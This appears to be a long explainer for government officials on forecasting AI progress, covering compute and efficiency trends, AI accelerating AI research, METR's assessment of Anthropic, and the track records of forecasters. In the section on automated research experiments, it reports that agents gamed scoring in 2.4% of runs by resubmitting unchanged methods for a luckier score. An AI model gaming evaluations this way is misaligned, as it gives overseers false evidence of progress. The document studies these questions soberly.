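An official can judge whether a trend will last by looking at what drives it. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimated that the compute used to train leading models grew about 3.5-fold a year. Spending grew 2.6-fold a year, and each dollar bought 1.35 times as much compute as the year before (2.6 × 1.35 ≈ 3.5).

Better algorithms and data also reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Multiplying this rate by the growth rate of compute gives growth in "effective compute" of about 21-fold a year, with efficiency accounting for more than half of it on a logarithmic scale. The sixfold figure is much less certain than the compute figure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver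 of AI progress* says the true rate may be tenfold or more, and that relaxing the statistical assumptions can change some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

Growth in training efficiency also depends partly on growth in compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. In his invented example, one method saves 10% of the compute at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If compute stopped growing, some efficiency gains would stop too.

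*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December by Anthropic's chief science officer, changes how outsiders should read compute trends. It disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ operations, and in many cases considerably less. The count includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Another user replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

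Outsiders had generally assumed higher compute figures. If they overestimated, they also attributed to compute some progress that came from better methods, so efficiency has probably improved faster than they thought. Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations to train one model, so a government that watches only for enormous training runs could miss the systems that interest it most. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning.

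Both drivers depend on money, which pays for chips and researchers. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) puts frontier companies' revenue growth, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

### What could slow progress

**Chips.** Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. For now, these developers can increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows by taking a larger share of it. But if they already use nearly half, that share can only slightly more than double, and after that their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply.

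**Power.** Developers expected to finish the first one-gigawatt data centre campuses for a single AI company in 2026. If the largest campus grew 2.6-fold a year, in line with the spending trend, it would need about 46 gigawatts by 2030, roughly Great Britain's peak demand on a winter evening. Spending at a single site therefore can't keep growing at the present rate for four more years without enormous new power supplies, though companies can spread the work over many sites.

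A shortage of chips or power would slow research before it prevented a company from training a model. One gigawatt can power very roughly half a million modern chips. If each does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, together they complete 10²⁶ operations in a little over two days.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens and projects that developers will have used all of it by some point between 2026 and 2032. Developers now rely more on text written by models and on reinforcement learning, which needs tasks rather than text. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, according to 机器之心. A data shortage would probably slow AI progress less in programming, where a computer can check the answers, than in fields such as management or teaching.

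**Finance.** Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026, down from 144% in the second, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow 4.7-fold in a year. But the company has committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company needs continued growth or investors willing to cover the difference. Radar Digital describes OpenAI's revenue as stagnant and cites a forecast that it will burn through $45 billion in cash.

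Companies can also choose to slow down. In late November Anthropic delayed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Six weeks is about a third of the doubling time at the faster rate.

An official can test how much any of these limits would matter by projecting a slowdown. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months until the end of 2027, and a shortage of chips or money then lengthens the doubling time to a year, the 50% horizon at the end of 2030 would still be about 3,200 hours, or more than a year and a half of work. A slowdown would have to begin very soon, or be almost complete, to keep AI from doing year-long software projects by then.

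### Forecasts based on compute

Before forecasters had a time horizon to extend, they tried to estimate how much compute human-level AI would need and when somebody could afford it. The best-known attempt is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), written for the charity Open Philanthropy. (TAI, or transformative AI, would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.) Cotra used several comparisons with nature. If the brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it has done around 10²⁴ by the age of about 30. Repeating all the computation done by animals' nervous systems during evolution would take around 10⁴¹. Cotra weighted each comparison, projected spending, efficiency and the price of computing, and estimated an even chance of transformative AI by about 2050.

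Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) accounted for AI's own effect on research and the economy. In his simulation, as models automate more tasks, they speed up the work on better chips and algorithms. He thought there was about a 50% chance that AI would go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them in less than three years.

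Estimates of this kind have since moved earlier. In 2022, Cotra changed the 2050 date to 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that by early 2026, compute-based models had central estimates in the 2030s. One likely reason is that efficiency appears to be improving faster than Cotra's 2020 model assumed. In that model, the compute needed for a given ability halved every two to three years. Halving every two and a half years would improve efficiency 16-fold in a decade. The sixfold annual rate that Ho and colleagues estimate would improve it about 60 million-fold, and no plausible error in chip prices could make nearly as much difference.

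The other major uncertainty is the amount of compute required. With effective compute growing 21-fold a year, each tenfold increase in the requirement delays the date by about nine months. The lifetime and evolution figures differ by 17 factors of ten, so the choice between them moves the date by about 13 years. If only physical compute grew, at 3.5-fold a year, the same choice would move it by 31 years. Depending on the assumptions a forecaster chooses, such a model can produce almost any date this century, even if the arithmetic is correct.

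Governments can partly check the lifetime figure against recent AI systems. An AI trained with 10²⁶ operations has used about a hundred times that figure, yet it still doesn't learn on the job as a person does. Either the brain does far more than 10¹⁵ operations a second or current methods learn much less efficiently than people, as Selsam's critics say. The evolution figure is far too large for any company to test. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test the assumptions of these forecasting models as rigorously as scientists test those of climate models, and compare past forecasts with what happened.

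## Estimating how much AI speeds up AI research

Extending a trend assumes that researchers will keep improving AI at roughly their past pace. Most people who expect human-level AI within four years think the pace will rise, because AI is taking over some of the researchers' work. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research produces many years of progress in months. Sarma and colleagues call AI's effect on AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in ability. An official who has time to check only one thing about a short timeline should probably check how much AI is speeding up AI research.

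### How the loop works and where it could stall

1. AI does part of the work at an AI company, such as writing code, running experiments or proposing what to try next.
2. Researchers therefore find improvements sooner.
3. The company combines the improvements with more chips and trains a better model.
4. The better model does more of the research, or does it faster, and the loop starts again.

Kokotajlo told the Senate that if AI did all of the research, people would be like "the board of directors to a company composed entirely of AIs".

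The supply of chips could limit how much AI speeds up AI research. If AI came up with improvements ten times as fast but the company had the same number of chips, most of the ideas would have to wait to be tested. Training a large model also takes weeks or months, however quickly AI writes the code.

Judgement could be a limit too, because someone has to decide which experiments to run on the available chips. An AI that ran experiments well but chose them badly would waste most of the chips. But Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that breakthrough ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI already does well. Anthropic accepts that more data and compute might never produce the judgement of a great researcher, but it thinks progress is unlikely to stall.

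Improvements may also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Suppose that doubling all the research ever done on AI doubles its efficiency *r* times. If AI did all the research on a fixed number of chips, and worked faster in proportion to its efficiency, each doubling of efficiency would take

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. With *r* at 2, that is 0.71, so if the first doubling took 12 months, the next two would take about eight and a half months and six. With *r* at 0.5, they would take two years and four years, and the loop would fade. Nobody has a reliable figure for *r*, because companies' chips and staff grew at the same time as their methods improved.

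### What partial automation can achieve

Until AI does all the research, the work left to people limits the gain. If AI makes a share *f* of the work go *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole goes

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

times faster. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, the whole goes 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.08) ≈ 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the gain could never pass 5, because people would still need a fifth of the original time. Making AI a hundred times faster at its share would raise the gain only from 3.6 to 4.8, while extending its share to 95% at the old speed would raise it to 6.9.

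In the formula, *f* is a share of the time people used to spend on research, so a company whose AI writes 80% of its code hasn't automated 80% of its research. The hours people spend checking the AI's work have to count against *s*. The formula holds only if the steps happen one after another and people keep doing the same mix of work.

That last assumption is the weakest. When code becomes cheap, people write more of it and run experiments they would once have skipped. Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the spring of 2026 as in 2024. In a July note, Kwa (2026), who works at METR, assumed that researchers had previously spent half their time coding. With a strictly fixed mix they could at most have doubled their output of code, so an eightfold rise rules such a mix out. Kwa used a standard economic formula that lets people shift towards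 whatever has become cheaper:

U = M^β

Here *M* is the growth in code, *β* is the share of time that coding used to take, and *U* is the researcher's overall speed-up. If *M* is 8 and *β* is 0.5, *U* is about 2.8. *U* falls to about 2 if AI needs nearly twice as many lines as a person for the same task, and further if much of the extra code is barely useful. Kwa's best guess is 2.5, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

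A company's research speeds up less than its researchers do, because the company has no more chips than before. Kwa uses a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the overall research speed-up equals the researchers' speed-up raised to the power of 0.55. Under this rule, researchers who work 2.8 times faster would make research as a whole about 1.8 times faster.

### What experiments have shown

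The most reliable way to measure a speed-up is to decide at random whether people may use AI on each task. METR did this in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. They took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% range 2% to 39% longer), yet they believed AI had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, so the trial is weak evidence about AI companies today, but it still gives reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed-up.

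METR began a larger trial that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February METR (2026) reported that ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (between 38% less and 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less (between 15% less and 9% more). Both ranges include zero, so AI may have made no difference. METR considers both results unreliable because it had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50 and many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they held back some tasks for that reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Those tasks would have shown a large gain, so METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured.

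Other experiments give AI the whole research task. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a study at Anthropic in which agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each behaviour, five agents had up to 48 hours to read the literature and repeatedly propose and test training methods, with about half an hour of computing for each attempt. The best methods reduced all ten behaviours. Models trained with them also did better than the untrained model on tests that the agents had never seen, and the methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

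Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven. But Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Part of the AI's advantage is that a company can afford many attempts, since an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, plus the cost of chips, while the researchers received $150. Agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for instance by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

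In some runs, Chen and colleagues also gave the agents a researcher's idea to start from, and those runs did no better than the ones in which the agents chose their own direction. But people had chosen the ten problems, and a computer could score the answers, so the study is weak evidence about whether AI can decide which problems are worth working on.

Mistakes are harder to catch in research that a computer can't score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor AI agents spot. Counting finished papers would then overstate progress, because the count would include flawed work.

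### What the companies report

AI companies have far more relevant data than outsiders, but they choose what to publish. Anthropic reported that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said AI let them produce about four times as much. Selsam, of OpenAI, has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

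Anthropic itself thinks that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that the true gain in March was somewhat below the poll's estimate. Redwood Research had guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research wanted to know what question the staff had answered and how long they had spent answering it. METR (2026) also criticized an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic had used to argue that the risk from automated research was very low, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

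Anthropic's tests are better evidence than its surveys. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done next. Mythos Preview's suggestion was judged better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. The 64% doesn't mean that AI has better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong, and another copy of Claude did the judging. The rise is more informative, because Anthropic tested both models on the same moments.

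### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The most thorough outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal test scores, compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

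METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR can't tell whether the estimate fell because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

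METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further increase over the next year. Outsiders can't properly check either finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks.

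The access did reveal a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. Under Anthropic's safety policy, an acceleration counts as dramatic at roughly a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

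An official can test METR's estimate by asking how fast researchers would have to work to produce it. At the yearly growth rates given earlier, 3.5-fold for compute and sixfold for efficiency, doubling the overall pace with no extra compute means that efficiency has to improve

(2 × ln 21 − ln 3.5) ÷ ln 6 ≈ 2.7

times as fast as usual. If researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally, the researchers' own speed-up has to be the square of that, or about 7. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in the same way and gets between four and nine, or perhaps ten once she allows for ideas getting harder to find.

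Cotra notes that staff at Anthropic informally report that its unreleased models speed them up by a factor of about 12, which fits. But participants in METR's first trial thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Kwa's estimate of a factor of 2.5 for the spring would imply an overall acceleration of only about 1.3 times. Either researchers at Anthropic became much faster by the autumn, when they had better models, or something besides AI explains more of the acceleration than METR guessed.

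### The AI Futures Project's forecast

Five days after METR published its assessment, Kokotajlo's group used it to revise its own forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Roughly, this means a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Before this update, even Kokotajlo, who expected automated research soonest, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

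They estimate that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. The arithmetic is probably METR's 1.9, with 80% of the increase credited to AI:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

In August, even the version of their model that used Kokotajlo's assumptions had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive.

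| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's recent progress in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, assuming exponential growth | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's graph of how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each extra point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulations that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 (median) |

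The five dates are close together, but the forecasts are not independent, because all the methods rely heavily on figures from one company. If those figures are wrong, most of the dates will be wrong in the same direction. The last method also keeps only simulations that were very unlikely under the model, which doesn't explain why the model failed to predict the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but reached no strong conclusion. They published quickly and say the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt these would change the overall picture.

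The forecast depends most on the choice between 1.9 and 1.4. With 1.4, the same arithmetic gives AI an effect of about 1.3, which would hardly be a surprise, since Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 this year. Some people think the public models made a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Lorica finds METR's result significant but cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

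The group's dates have moved before. In April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported only slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence in them. Three months later, a single company's report persuaded them to make a much larger change. The group deserves credit for revising its forecasts in public, but a minister shouldn't treat 2027 as settled, because the next assessment could move the date in either direction.

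### Figures to request from a laboratory

A few internal figures from the leading AI laboratories would settle more of this disagreement than another forecast would. An official could ask each laboratory for them every quarter, in confidence where necessary, although some may not answer unless the law requires it.

| Figure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Scores of every model on one fixed set of tests, including unreleased models, with the date each was ready | Whether progress has really sped up. Release dates can hide or exaggerate a change. |
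| Share of research hours, by type of work, that AI has taken over | The value of *f*. Sarma and colleagues would reconsider long timelines if AI had substantially automated more than half of AI research. |
| Time taken on tasks assigned at random to the newest model or an older one | How much each new model adds. Staff who refuse to work without AI may accept last year's version. |
| Compute used for training, experiments and customers, and how long experiments wait for chips | Whether extra compute explains the progress, and whether chips are holding researchers back. |
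| Compute needed to reach a fixed score, and the number of researchers, year by year | How fast methods are improving, and whether each improvement takes more work than the last. |
| Results of experiments proposed by AI and by people, when those choosing between them don't know which is which | Whether AI's judgement is catching up. |
| Share of AI's research that people check, and the errors that later audits find | Whether the company is gaining speed by letting mistakes through. |
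| The company's own estimates of its speed-up, with ranges and earlier versions | Whether its public statements match what it believes. |

These figures are most useful together. If AI's share of research hours rose from 80% to 95% but scores climbed no faster, a shortage of chips, poor judgement or diminishing returns would probably be limiting progress, and the official should move the expected date later. If scores rose faster while compute and the number of researchers grew no faster than before, AI would be the most likely cause, and a projection based on the old trend would give too late a date.

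## Collecting and weighing forecasts

Few outsiders have seen the figures in that table, so most people who forecast human-level AI have to guess them. Their forecasts range from 2027 to after 2050. An official can't yet tell who is right, but she can find out whom each group asked, how it worded the question, and how well similar forecasters have done on questions that already have answers.

### Who makes the forecasts and what they now say

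The largest surveys go to researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. Katja Grace has led four of them, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The median date of 2047 mentioned earlier comes from the 2,778 people who answered in 2023. They also gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027, and anyone who quotes the median should quote this figure too. AI Impacts summarises the 2024 round as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought" in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Those researchers answered before any model had a time horizon of an hour. They know how AI works, but they were not selected for their skill at forecasting.

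The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel every month for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, people in the industry, members of the public and 60 superforecasters, who did exceptionally well in earlier tournaments on world events. Because the panel keeps the same members, a change in its answers usually means that people have changed their minds.

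In April and May 2026, LEAP asked about AGI, which it defined as an AI on sale that beats nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of their useful desk tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave 2047.

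The 2050 date is easy to misquote because it leaves out the other 20%. Including it lowers the chance of this happening by 2039 to about 20% (0.8 × 0.25) and moves the date at which the chance reaches 50% to around 2057. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* cover the next two waves, which dealt with AI's risks and benefits.

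LEAP's best-known forecast dates from 2025, when panellists read three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the one with the fastest progress, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops cancer cures by itself. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported that experts gave this scenario a 23% chance.

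The survey asked experts what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose the fastest scenario as the best match. An expert would answer 23% if they saw a 23% chance that everyone would choose it, but also if they were certain that AI would fall just short and expected 23% of the panel to judge it generously. The comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute had also presented the answers as probabilities, and changed the wording after readers objected. A minister can say that experts expected about a quarter of the panel to choose the fastest scenario, but cannot say that they gave the scenario a one-in-four chance of happening.

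On the website Metaculus, anyone can enter a probability, which the site scores once the answer is known. Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait for AGI on its questions fell from 50 years to five, counting from 2025. They put the central estimates of prediction markets in the 2030s. In these markets, people trade contracts that pay, say, £1 if an event happens, so a price of 30p suggests a 30% chance. Prices are a less reliable guide to the chances of distant events. At 5% interest, a certain £1 at the end of 2040 is worth about 50p today, so even a trader who was sure of AGI by then wouldn't pay much more, unless the market paid interest on her stake.

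Small groups of specialists give the earliest dates. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November that Sentinel, a team that watches for global catastrophes, had moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The AI Futures Project had shortened its forecasts nine days earlier.

| Group | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
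| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | About 20% by 2039, 50% by about 2057 |
| Metaculus users, 2025 | An AI passes a fixed set of tests | About 2030 |
| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

Differences in definition explain only part of this spread. The AI Futures Project's event requires more capable AI than LEAP's does, yet its forecast date is almost 30 years earlier.

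### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. But a well-calibrated forecaster can still be unhelpful. Suppose 50 out of 100 events happen. One forecaster gives every event a 50% chance. Another gives 80% to half of them, of which 40 happen, and 20% to the rest, of which 10 happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps distinguish the more likely events from the less likely ones.

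The Brier score rewards both qualities. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In the example above, the second forecaster averages 0.16.

A forecast of 23% scores 0.59 if the event happens (0.77²) and 0.05 if it doesn't (0.23²). A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score. If she believes the chance is 23%, she can expect to score about 0.18 by saying so and about 0.31 by saying 60%.

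Predictions without probabilities are harder to judge. The investor-run State of AI Report (2026) has graded 69 of its own predictions, made between 2018 and 2025, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Few commentators check their own predictions so openly, but whether a 48% hit rate is excellent or poor depends on how likely the predicted events were.

### Who was too slow and who was too fast

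In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters 172 questions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions that now have answers. On three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters gave an average chance of about 12% to the scores that AI went on to reach, and AI experts gave about 30%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025, so those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

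These people were too optimistic about at least one technology, hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected it to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. Superforecasters and experts had nearly identical overall scores across the 38 questions. Neither group beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the number of questions about slow-moving quantities and unlikely events.

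In one survey, 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that they predicted benchmark results well but AI's effects in the world less accurately. The table compares some of their median answers with forecasts from the other groups.

| Question | Who | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of AI gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2035 | 2025 |
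| The same | Experts, 2022 | 2030 | 2025 |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Survey of 421 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks), end of 2025 | Survey of 421 | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | Survey of 421 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Survey of 421 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans who call technology the country's main problem | Survey of 421 | 2% | About 0.6% |
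| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

The last row is a reason to worry about relying on LEAP's long-range forecasts. While the survey was still open, METR published a time horizon close to the experts' forecast for December.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked several groups' forecasts, including his own, against what happened over the past 18 months. He had forecast that AI would score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and it reached 94% in September 2026. The median researcher in the 2024 survey expected that it would take until about 2054 for AI to solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Forecasters did better on the economy,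 where most rightly expected no large effect on output or employment yet.

Company leaders made the opposite mistake and expected progress too soon. Todd suggests that when they said something would take six months, it took between six and 18. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later, his company, Anthropic, reported that AI was writing more than 80% of its code, which fits Todd's rule fairly well.

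But Todd argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and some forecasts have missed by more than his rule allows. The anonymous AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports that one of five settled predictions came true. The four that failed include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and a prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. The ledger selects the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

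The accuracy of forecasts also varies with the kind of work. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra named five tasks that she thought AI had an 80% chance of mastering during the year, and five harder ones that she gave a 20% chance. She graded her forecasts in August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI was well ahead of them in mathematics, a little ahead in playing and designing games, and roughly on schedule in making videos and organising events. No AI was close to organising a wedding for 100 guests, one of the tasks she had given a 20% chance. Overall, AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, though she had chosen easily specified tasks, which tend to suit AI.

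### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario follows a fictional company whose AI automates coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. It contains enough numbers and dates to check how quickly events are following it. In the project's grading, a pace of 100% means that AI is on the scenario's schedule, and 50% means that it is moving half as fast.

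AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that progress was at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, not in June as predicted. Its annualized revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion.

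The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, so the figure comes from averaging within categories first, which keeps compute from dominating. Averaging the predictions separately would have given 75%, and taking the median 84%. By August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70–90%. The scenario had been wrong about China by then, which had not merged its AI projects as described.

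Progress slower than the AI 2027 scenario doesn't by itself show that its authors were too optimistic. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of possible futures, and most of the authors' own median dates were later than the scenario's. If actual progress has been 70–90% as fast as the scenario, those medians may have been too late.

The grading of the scenario is limited evidence because its creators mark their own work and some items rest on guesses. In August, the speed-up of research by AI was far behind the scenario. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that it was five months ahead. Much of that change came from a new estimate of a quantity that nobody measures directly. The scenario's boldest prediction, a jump from automated coding to superintelligence within a year, can't be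 graded yet because its date hasn't arrived.

### Why a good record may not carry over to human-level AI

The wording of a question changes the answer even when the definition of the milestone stays the same. AI Impacts asks some researchers for the year by which AI will have a given chance of reaching a milestone, and others for the chance that AI will reach it by a given year. Both versions should produce the same forecast, but Sarma and colleagues report that such differences in wording can shift the forecast date by 10 to 15 years. An official can measure the effect by giving each version to a random half of the panel.

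Self-selection is harder to correct. The 2025 survey recruited mainly through social media and an AI newsletter. Half of those who answered expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. People who find the subject silly rarely fill in such surveys. The short-term answers still have some value, because respondents who gave dates before 2030 were about as accurate on that year's questions as those who gave later dates.

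Forecasters also read each other. If *n* people make equally large errors and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, their average is only as accurate as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent people. With 100 forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. If Sentinel and the AI Futures Project both moved because of METR's report on Anthropic, an official should count their revisions largely as one piece of evidence. Asking people what changed their minds is the easiest way to find out.

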